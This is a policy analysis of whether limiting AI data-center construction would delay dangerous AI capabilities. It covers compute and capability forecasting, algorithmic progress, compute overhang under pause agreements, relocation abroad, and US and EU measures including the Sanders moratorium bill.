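Knowing who owns the chips does not show who will use them or for what. At Omaha, Epoch AI names Google as the owner of the chips but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". When an AI company rents compute from a cloud company, the two often keep secret which sites the deal covers.

Colossus 1 changed purpose when Anthropic took over all of its capacity, more than 220,000 GPUs, in May 2026. Anthropic wanted the site mainly so that paying customers could use its Claude models more, which is inference rather than training. Technical problems may have contributed to the handover. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into mismatched chips and communication delays when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers.

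The lease may not last either. Anthropic's monthly payments are due to run until 2029, but it can leave on 90 days' notice, according to documents seen by Reuters and described in IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese news report. The lease is therefore a weak basis for predicting how the site will be used in 2028.

The deal happened because both companies had misjudged how much compute they would need. SpaceX told investors that it was a way to earn money from idle capacity, while Anthropic had too little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026 but was on a path that could make it 80 times bigger. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by the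 time of the deal, and that customers were complaining about outages and usage limits. If Anthropic could be wrong by a factor of eight about its own growth within a single year, it could give at best an honest guess on a form asking how it would use a site two years ahead.

Operators also have to plan around chips that they have never used. Engineers at Meta describe the process in unusual detail. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, explain that operators decide how many accelerators to buy 6 to 12 months before the next generation is generally available, using limited performance and power data from the manufacturer. Meta had 150 MW for a cluster of GB200s and had to choose between fewer chips at full power and more chips at reduced power. The engineers looked for the power limit *p* that gave the greatest total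 throughput:

total throughput = number of chips that fit at limit *p* × performance of each chip at limit *p*

Their simulations showed that cutting each chip's power from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce its performance by only 5 percent, while the extra chips this made possible would raise the whole cluster's output by 9 percent. They settled on 960 watts, which left room for about 86,000 GPUs.

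The plan was close. Meta installed about 83,000 GPUs because of constraints such as the capacity of its network switches. After taking measurements on the running chips, its engineers raised the power limit to 1,020 watts, which improved performance by 2 to 3 percent. Meta therefore lacked some facts about the hardware when it committed itself, but those facts changed the size of the cluster by a few percent, which is much smaller than the uncertainty over use.

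Meta's engineers did not predict whether the cluster would be used for training or inference. It could do either, so they designed its power supply for pre-training, the most demanding job it might be given. An authority that found a site equipped for a huge pre-training run therefore could not conclude that its owner planned one.

### A worked estimate

These uncertainties can be put into numbers for a site like Abilene, which has about 400,000 GPUs and a total facility power of slightly more than a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* page rates the whole site at 2.02 × 10^21 operations per second when its chips work with 8-bit numbers, or about 5 × 10^15 for each GPU. With 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, the chips run at half that speed, 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Suppose the site achieves 40 percent of the 16-bit rate for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

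400,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP

This is about seven times the training compute of Grok 4. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which would double the result. The earlier estimate of 5 × 10^27 for Abilene used the 8-bit rating, but with a lower share of rated speed and a shorter run. These choices change the answer by only a factor of about two, much as an error in measuring the site's power would.

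The share of the site that goes to a single model matters more. A developer might devote all 400,000 GPUs to one run, or give it a tenth of them and use the rest to serve customers and run experiments. With a tenth of the GPUs, the run would get 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than Grok 4 had in 2025.

Methods also improve between the order and the training run. Researchers express this algorithmic progress as a yearly factor. At a factor of three, a result that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 FLOP in a year. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by the gain since a reference date, here the date of the order. The yearly factor is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on what counts as the same result. For example, a measure based on pre-training alone leaves out gains from better post-training. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table below uses 3 to 16 and assumes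 that the pace holds for the two years it takes to build the site.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Compute available in 100 days | 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Share used for one model | 10 percent | 100 percent |
| Training compute | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Gain from better methods in two years | 3 × 3 = 9 | 16 × 16 = 256 |
| Effective compute | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 8.8 × 10^29 FLOP |

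The high case is about 284 times the low case, for the same building with the same chips. With Barnett's upper figure of 60 a year, the gap would be 4,000-fold. Neither extreme is a forecast, and each requires two assumptions to fall at the same end of their ranges. Uncertainty over the share of the site accounts for a factor of 10, and uncertainty over methods for a factor of 28. Epoch AI's usual margin of error for power spans a factor of only about 2, so more accurate satellite images would hardly narrow the range.

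Waiting would greatly reduce the uncertainty, because shortly before a training run the company has both of the table's unknowns on file. Reviewers who decide at the infrastructure stage are therefore poorly informed, at least about effective compute.

If a company had ordered this site when Grok 4 came out, the low case would still give a model about six times Grok 4's compute in effective terms, and the high case would give about 1,800 times as much. An authority could have said with some confidence that the site would be able to support a model well beyond Grok 4 if someone chose to train one there, but it could not have said how far beyond.

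### Why known compute does not give capability

An authority that knew exactly how much compute a future model would get could still misjudge what the model would be able to do. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. GPT-5 was more capable. An official who ranked the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order and might have examined the weaker model more closely. More compute still tends to help, but in this case changes in method outweighed the difference in compute within six months at a single company.

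METR's time horizons show how quickly a forecast can go out of date. METR estimated a 50 percent time horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. Extrapolating from the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues had found would have given about three and a half hours. METR revised its method between the two evaluations, and the later figure is only a lower bound, so the sixteenfold rise is not exact. The 13 months from February 2025 to March 2026 is also the average time that US sites with their own power took to open. An authority that approved such a site in February 2025, using the best published trend, could have expected models that handle an afternoon's work, but by the time the site opened, models could handle two full working days.

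The trend line's direction was right, and a reviewer who had allowed for a faster pace would have come closer. But knowing the site's compute would not have helped much in choosing that pace. To turn a site's FLOP into a time horizon, the reviewer would have needed to know how much each extra unit of compute lengthens the horizon, which changes as methods change.

### Predicting loss and predicting danger

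Developers can forecast a model's cross-entropy loss well before training. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Each prediction receives a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 1.39 for one quarter. The cross-entropy loss is the average penalty over all the tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions.

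*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* explains that this loss falls reliably as compute and data increase. These relationships, known as scaling laws, have allowed companies to invest huge sums with a fair idea of what they would get. Loss also corresponds reasonably well to performance on many economically valuable tasks. This is the best available evidence that a model's quality can be predicted from its inputs.

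The first difficulty for a reviewer at the infrastructure stage is that chips are only one of those inputs. Scaling laws also depend on the amount of training data, and adding compute without enough data brings diminishing returns. The paper, written in 2025, puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens and cites an estimate of about 300 trillion for the world's total stock. A developer ordering chips for a site like Abilene may still have to decide how much text to use, how many weights to train and how much compute to save for post-training.

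A second difficulty is that even a perfect forecast of the loss could miss a dangerous ability, because the loss is an average over all the training data and the ability may depend on a tiny part of it. Suppose one token in a million comes from text about breaking into computer networks. If the loss on those tokens fell from 3 to 1, a large improvement, the average would fall by only 0.000002, too little for anyone watching it to notice.

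Dangerous tasks also tend to have many steps, so a small improvement at each step can greatly improve a model's chance of completing the whole task. If a cyberattack takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it will complete the attack about 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will succeed about 82 percent of the time. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the model cannot correct its mistakes. If a test recorded only completed attacks, the ability would seem to appear suddenly. According to the paper, models occasionally display such "emergent" abilities, which nobody had predicted from their training objectives.

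The same arithmetic partly supports the view that dangerous abilities can be predicted. Someone who had measured the success rate per step in successive models would have seen it climb towards 99 percent and could have warned of what was coming. Such forecasts require a series of earlier models and tests designed for the particular danger, but not the new model itself. An authority could therefore have them at the infrastructure stage, with wide margins of error, if someone had been running the tests for several years.

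Whether an ability leads to harm depends on decisions that the developer makes much later, or that someone else makes. The developer chooses the filters, decides who gets access, and may or may not protect the weights from theft.

Existing models set a minimum for what an authority should expect. If a model available today can help an amateur find flaws in software, the owner of a much larger site will very probably be able to train one that can do the same, since the methods already exist. Tests of current models can therefore inform a reviewer about dangers that have begun to appear, but they are least useful for dangers that no model has yet shown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged loss of human control to be beyond current systems, so a reviewer could extrapolate only from partial abilities that might or might not combine to make it possible.

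## Would limiting construction limit dangerous capabilities?

An authority can delay a model without predicting what the model will do. If AI improves only as fast as developers add compute, a limit on new data centers will delay dangerous abilities along with useful ones, including abilities that nobody has thought to test for. If most improvement comes from better methods, or if the chips go to another country, the same limit will cause very little delay despite its high cost.

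### From compute growth to capability growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make an explicit case that less compute means slower progress. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Here Y is the 50 percent time horizon, C is training compute, A is the multiplier that better methods provide, and F can be any smooth function. They also assume that methods improve through experiments, which need compute too:

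dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast methods improve, and E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Economists have long used this equation to model research in other industries, usually with the number of researchers in place of E.

The result comes from comparing growth rates. If s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent, then

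growth of Y = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

Dividing the equation for methods by A shows that A grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so methods settle into

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Developers divide their research compute between training and experiments. If the split stays the same, C and E grow at the same rate, and

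growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Time horizons and compute both grew at fairly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model is possible only if s was constant too. If s stays constant, time horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth. Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving it means that compute that used to grow fivefold a year would grow by the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold.

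If s is constant, a plot of time horizon against compute for models that share the same methods, with logarithmic scales on both axes, should be a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose members differ in size but hardly in method. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from scores on standard tests. A single slope for all 30 data points gave an R-squared of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

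The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same text, so the largest may have had too little data to make full use of its compute. When the researchers counted only the compute that a well-balanced training run would have needed to reach the same loss, R-squared rose to 0.949. At the slope of about 0.45, ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 if methods stay the same.

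Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this evidence decisive, since it comes from only two families. The test also covers only s, not the more disputed part of their model, which is the assumption that experimental compute determines how fast methods improve.

### How long the delay would last

OpenAI forecasts that growth in its compute spending will slow from about 2028. On that path, Whitfill and colleagues project that a 50 percent time horizon of one month will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. When they let s decline as compute grows, as results for the largest models weakly suggest, the delay to a one-week horizon increases from two years to seven.

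Those dates are already too late because they extend the seven-month doubling time, which recent models have far outpaced. The proportional rule also applies to a faster trend. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months and the best model starts at 16 hours. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so reaching it takes 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months. If compute grows half as fast, each doubling takes eight months, and reaching a one-month horizon takes 27 months.

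| Target time horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Compute grows half as fast | The same, but research staff keep growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | 5 months | 11 months | 10 months |
| One month (167 hours) | 13.5 months | 27 months | 25 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 56 months | 51 months |

The last column uses a version of the model in which researchers' work also improves methods. With estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces time horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

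All these figures assume the slowdown starts immediately and affects the compute developers use for research. A developer could soften the slowdown for a year or two by shifting chips from serving customers to research.

Whitfill and colleagues do not consider a complete halt to construction, but their equation for methods suggests that, with E fixed, methods would keep improving by a smaller factor each year. If β is 1, an illustrative value, and methods were improving 3.5-fold a year before the halt, the rate that the researchers infer from their data, then methods would improve about 2.3-fold in the first year after it, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.4-fold in the third.

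### Methods that are cheap to discover

If researchers can find better methods with very few chips, a limit on data centers will hardly slow them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how many chips this research needs. Barnett chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because their developers had described the training in detail, and he listed 36 pre-training innovations used in them or their predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used to train every model for the original paper, including side experiments, and recorded the combined speed of the hardware. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP. Some of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a whole model to check the result.

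Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. Researchers could still have developed about half of them with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, and about half with no more than eight H100 GPUs. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the improvement of methods.

A halt to data-center construction would be much looser than either of these caps, because it would leave every existing chip in place. The experiments behind the transformer, the network design that nearly all current language models use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight GPUs. Abilene could do that much computation in a tenth of a second at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier.

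But published papers mostly describe experiments that worked, and researchers may have spent far more compute on those that failed. Developers may also have to test an innovation again at a much larger scale before they use it in an expensive training run. Barnett didn't count the compute for failed experiments or larger tests, and he also left out post-training and the methods that closed developers keep secret.

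The compute behind a typical innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will require 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. That is still ten to a hundred times less compute than frontier training runs used in 2025, and a cloud company can rent out a thousand chips within days.

### Gains that depend on scale

A method that takes little compute to discover may still need a lot of compute before it brings much benefit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better methods made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten, and published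 estimates for others added less than another factor of ten. Together, these innovations could explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, far short of 22,000.

They found much of the missing gain by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older network design, at several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. When they extrapolated these results to the compute used in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it came from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and training data, both of which yield larger gains at larger scale.

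The transformer therefore supports both studies. Researchers discovered it with eight GPUs, but most of its value comes from using it with far more. Researchers could still discover its successor under a construction limit, but they might gain much less from it.

This also affects how long a construction limit would remain useful. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett warns that better methods could eventually let someone train a catastrophically dangerous model on a small, unmonitored cluster, or even on a single consumer GPU, which would make a limit on large data centers useless. A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.5-fold a year, while a 100-fold gain over the same period is about 1.5-fold a year. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, small clusters become more powerful at no more than the slower rate, and the limit stays useful for longer.

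The study's evidence on this point is suggestive at best. The largest model in its scaling experiments had 29 million weights, compared with 405 billion in the largest Llama 3.1 model, so the results have to be extrapolated across a roughly 14,000-fold difference in size. The study also focused on network design up to 2023, before post-training contributed so much to the abilities of "reasoning" models.

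### AI systems that do AI research

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that only compute limits research. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems find better methods, those methods produce more capable AI systems, and the cycle accelerates without new chips. If that cycle began, progress could speed up even after construction stopped.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would begin. (Whitfill is a co-author of this paper too.) Improvement accelerates, with compute and human staff held constant, if

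a + b × c > 1

All three letters are elasticities, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 percent. The direct effect of better methods on the pace of discovery, *a*, is well below 1 in most industries because researchers find the easy ideas first. The effect of better methods on AI capability is *b*, and the effect of AI capability on the pace of discovery is *c*. If AI systems contribute little to research, *c* is close to zero and the total stays below 1. As they contribute more, both rise.

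Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the total passes 1 if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. By that estimate, the cycle cannot yet sustain itself. But they call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they find ample evidence that the figure has been rising.

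The timing of a construction limit therefore matters. Before the threshold, slower compute growth would probably delay the more capable systems that could push research past it. After the threshold, developers could accelerate using chips they already had. A shortage of chips might still hold them back, since AI systems doing research need to run experiments, as human researchers do. Cunningham and colleagues list experimental compute among the possible bottlenecks. They want AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data and different uses of compute, so that such bottlenecks can be measured.

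### Sites already under construction

A government that refused every new project could still see compute at the world's largest site grow about 2.2-fold a year until January 2028, unless it also stopped work in progress. Epoch AI's forecasts imply that projects already under way will produce all of that growth, which is almost exactly the rate that counts as "halved" in the worked example.

Decisions on new data centers affect compute much later, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a US site takes two years on average to open. At that pace, if a government had refused every proposal from October 2026, the first blocked sites would otherwise have opened in late 2028. If models' time horizons doubled every four months in the meantime, they would have reached one month about a year before that.

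Halting construction already under way would take effect sooner than blocking new projects, but the owners would have spent much more. Operators could still add compute by replacing old chips with better ones, so a government that wanted to hold compute constant would have to limit chips as well as buildings. Limits that apply to each site separately are also weaker because a developer can spread training across several data centers that each comply.

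### Compute overhang

A government might prefer to let construction continue and restrict only training. The drawback is that installed compute would keep building up, allowing capabilities to jump quickly when the restriction ends or someone breaks it. This buildup is called compute overhang.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for two rival countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. They agree to stop making their models more capable but to continue safety research. The gap between their models stays the same, but installed compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year.

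If the follower secretly breaks the agreement, its models advance each month by

follower's progress = own research + 0.106 × remaining gap

The last term represents methods that the follower picks up from the leader. At first these account for 81 percent of its progress, but they contribute less as the gap closes. A follower that starts cheating when the pause begins therefore needs 12 months to catch up, although it is only six months behind. If it waits a year before cheating, it has more chips for its own research and catches up in 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.74 months.

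The leader has to detect the cheating and respond within that time. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret program. To deter cheating, this number must be at least 0.383 / w, where w is the catch-up time in months. When the catch-up time is 12 months, this minimum gives inspectors a 32 percent chance of discovering the program in time, which is enough to deter the follower. As w shrinks, the countries have to pay for more monitoring. In Gan's example, neither will pay for more than 0.0556 discoveries a month, because the monitoring would then cost more than the agreement is worth to them. The required monitoring reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, the agreement is no longer worth its cost to either side.

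The countries could cooperate until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could not start cooperating if it cost twice as much. Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, and the figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the values that each country places on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The more general result is that cheating succeeds faster the later it starts, as long as compute keeps growing during the pause.

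That result requires the follower's research capacity to grow. If a cap on construction and chips held that capacity constant, a follower that cheated in month 24 would take as long to catch up as one that cheated on the first day, because it would start with the same gap and the same research capacity. Gan does not solve this case, but setting growth to zero in the equation gives a catch-up time of about 15 months at every date. That is more than twice the 6.89 months the agreement requires, so in this model the cap removes the time limit.

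A construction limit and a training pause can support each other. Under a construction limit alone, developers can keep training on the chips they have, while under a training pause alone, they can accumulate chips for a sudden restart. When a training pause ended, they could put every idle chip to work right away, whereas after a construction limit they would have to wait for buildings and power. In both cases, they could immediately use any better methods they had found in the meantime.

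### Relocation to other countries

Relocation means that a company refused permission in one jurisdiction builds in another. To see how easily delay might push companies abroad, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the value of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries. Their model included building costs, equipment, electricity, taxes, time to operation and revenue over 12 years. In the United States, such a site would be worth about $10 billion to its owner. A one-year delay would reduce that value by about $550 million, or 5.5 percent. Doubling the price of electricity would reduce it by $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives would reduce it by $338 million.

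The United States ranks second of the ten, behind the United Arab Emirates. If its projects alone took a year longer, it would fall to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. A slow review could therefore drive some projects abroad even if the authority approved every project.

Still, a loss of 5.5 percent would not force a company to leave. In the same model, a 5 percent rise in revenue increases the site's value by about 8.5 percent, so a company that expected to earn slightly more from a US site might accept the delay. Outright refusal, by contrast, would force the company to go elsewhere or give up. The model also covers sites too small for frontier training, and the researchers trust its general trends more than its exact figures.

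Other countries would struggle to host all the data centers that the United States refused. The Gulf states generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite waits of up to seven years for a grid connection in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Even in peacetime, a new data center in the Emirates takes nearly two years to open, so relocation would usually involve some delay.

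The United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, compared with 14 percent in China and less than 5 percent in the European Union. A US limit would therefore cover most of the sites where companies now train frontier models. But those are shares of existing chips. Factories would keep making new ones, and manufacturers would look for buyers elsewhere if US sites could not take them.

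Supporters of a construction limit can reply that a government could control chips too. China's main shortage is chips. It has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, but in 2025 it probably made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States. US export controls already restrict China's access to the most advanced chips. The United States could extend such controls to any country that did not adopt a similar limit, and a moratorium bill from Senator Bernie Sanders includes an export clause.

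However, applying that policy to Finland, Canada and India would deny chips to friendly countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend almost the opposite, that democracies form a coalition to build AI infrastructure together. They worry that if democracies slow down while China speeds up, authoritarian governments will have more say over how AI develops. They also think such governments are more likely to cause catastrophic accidents, because those governments suppress dissent and hide failures.

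Chip controls may also gain less time than their supporters hope. To represent hardware restrictions, Gan halved the growth of the follower's research capacity, which raised the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate at which the follower copied the leader's methods raised it to 14.9. In this example, slowing the copying of methods gains more time than slowing the growth of rivals' compute, although stricter hardware controls could also cut the compute rivals start with.

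Restraint by only one country might increase the danger. Gan tested a policy that slows the leader whenever the monthly risk of catastrophe from its models gets too high. When a rival did not slow down, the policy raised the probability of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because the rival caught up just as the models became most dangerous. These probabilities come from an illustrative scenario, and the policy is not a construction limit. But a construction limit that slowed only the leader could have the same effect.

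A reciprocal agreement would avoid much of this. If the United States and China both capped their compute, companies could not escape the limit by moving from one to the other, and the time available to respond to cheating would stop shrinking. Third countries would still have to join or go without chips. Gan's results also suggest that waiting would make an agreement harder. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months at the start of a pause. That is less than the 6.89 months needed, so the countries could not cooperate at the baseline cost of monitoring. A cap would be easier to sustain while their shares of compute are as unequal as 75 and 14 percent, but the country with 14 percent would have good reason to refuse it.

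## What have governments tried at this stage?

The US government tried to count AI data centers before anyone in Congress proposed to stop them. It later tried to control how many chips each foreign country could buy, and the European Union began to require notice of large models. Officials designed these measures with dangerous models in mind, but none let them refuse permission for a domestic data center. State and local governments have paused or refused many data centers, nearly always because of electricity, water, noise or land.

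### Measures aimed at models

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or owned a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power to the Commerce Department. The requirement covered any cluster that sat in a single data center, had a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second when training AI. Companies that trained or intended to train a model with more than 10^26 operations also had to report on the training, how they protected the weights and their safety tests. The order based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense.

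The executive order's threshold for reporting a computing cluster was high for its time. By Epoch AI's estimates, the GPUs that trained GPT-4 had about a thirteenth of the necessary speed, while the Abilene data center has about ten times the threshold speed, measured with 16-bit numbers. The order would have given the government a confidential list of the largest sites and their owners, information that companies often hide from the public. It did not require owners to report who would rent the chips or what for, and it gave the Commerce Department no power to delay or refuse anything. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished its rule for regular reports.

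A week earlier, the department had issued the AI diffusion rule, which governed exports of AI chips. Buyers in 18 allied countries could import chips almost freely, and buyers in China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could import almost none. Every other country had a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs through 2027, though companies that met strict security standards could apply for more. Commerce officials would have decided on the licences. The department cited national security, including the danger that hostile governments might use advanced AI to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

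This rule went further than the executive order because it would have limited some future models before anyone designed them. Grok 4's training run used the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, so a capped country could not have imported enough chips for a run of that size without the larger allowance. But the cap depended on the country and the buyer, and officials would not have examined what a particular site might train. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with the lower-ranked countries.

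The EU's AI Act applies later, when a developer has a particular model in mind. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The reason for the early notice, according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the law), is that training takes a lot of planning, including allocating compute in advance, so developers can know that a model will pass the threshold before they finish training it.

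The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, Abilene's GPUs would pass 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours. Anyone who orders a site of that size can be sure it will be able to train a model above the threshold. But a company that has ordered the chips without settling on a model has nothing to notify, so the duty to notify may begin a year or two after it commits the money.

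### The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a U.S. Senate bill to stop data-center construction, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214). The House version is H.R. 9442.

A site counts as an AI data center under the bill if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts or a cooling system that brings liquid to the hardware. An inspector could check these physical features without knowing what the chips were doing. The 20-kilowatt threshold is above what common racks draw and below what Nvidia's AI racks draw.

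Twenty megawatts would power about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, a fiftieth of the number at Abilene. The bill would therefore stop many sites that are far too small to train a frontier model. But a low threshold makes it harder for a developer to avoid the law by linking several small sites. The bill also counts adjoining sites with the same owner as one.

Under the bill, construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed" once it became law. Because of the word "proceed", the ban would cover half-finished projects, including those expected to expand the largest sites. On a plain reading, the ban on upgrading would also stop owners from replacing old chips with better ones. A limit on a site's power would allow such replacements. The bill contains no exemption for research or national defence and no compensation for owners who have to stop partway. It would not stop anyone from training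 models on chips already in operation.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met the conditions below and expressly ended it.

| Subject | What the new laws would have to ensure |
|---|---|
| AI products | The federal government reviews and approves them before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity" |
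| Workers and wealth | Policies prevent job losses from AI, and AI companies share their wealth with the public |
| Bills and environment | New data centers do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment |
| Local consent | Affected communities can approve or reject each project |
| Subsidies and labor | New data centers get no government subsidy and create union jobs with strong standards |

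One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions. The conditions are a public bargaining position. AI companies want to build, so the bill gives them a reason to accept rules on products, wages and local consent that they might otherwise oppose.

The argument for the bill is largely about the risks of AI itself. Its findings cite ten warnings from business leaders and scientists, six of which are about machines taking over human work. Another is an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity. Only one of the ten describes a data center, Meta's site in Louisiana.

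Yet nobody would assess any individual site for model risk. A company could not apply for approval or show that its project was safe. The bill would stop a 30-megawatt, liquid-cooled site for hospital software as well as the world's largest training cluster. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, with at least eleven kinds of information, including finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and land agreements. The reports would not have to include the number of chips, the companies renting them or the models trained on them. The Secretary could use subpoenas and inspections to learn these facts, but the bill would not require it.

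The first condition, federal approval of AI products, addresses model risk most directly. But approval would come after the developer had trained the model and before its release. Someone could steal the weights in the meantime, and the condition does not cover a model that its developer keeps for internal use.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) applies to training rather than data-center construction, so on its own it would let companies build up a compute overhang.

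The moratorium bill also prohibits exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would lift the moratorium. A company that could not build in Ohio could not send the same chips to Finland unless Finland had laws providing for government approval of AI products, protection against job losses and everything else in the table. The export ban would start immediately and has no end date, so it would continue after the moratorium ended for any country without such laws.

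Congress has not passed the bill. If it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The argument over moratoriums

Supporters of a pause often begin with information that companies have refused to disclose. In *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, Ruddock (2025) writes that in 2021 journalists in The Dalles, Oregon, wanted to know how much water Google's data centers there used before the company built two more. In Newton County, Georgia, Meta's data center reportedly uses about 10 percent of the county's daily water. Ruddock also quotes Julie Bolthouse, a conservation official who lives in the Virginia county with the world's largest concentration of huge data centers, who says the goal is to slow down and figure out what people are doing. More than 200 groups called for a national moratorium in December 2025,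 and Sanders announced his support that month.

Critics who want more regulation of AI have also objected to moratoriums. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, published by the Brookings Institution, Turner Lee and West stress the need to hold companies accountable. The text of the Sanders bill supports their objection on one point, since developers could keep training and releasing models while construction stopped, and no new agency would be monitoring them.

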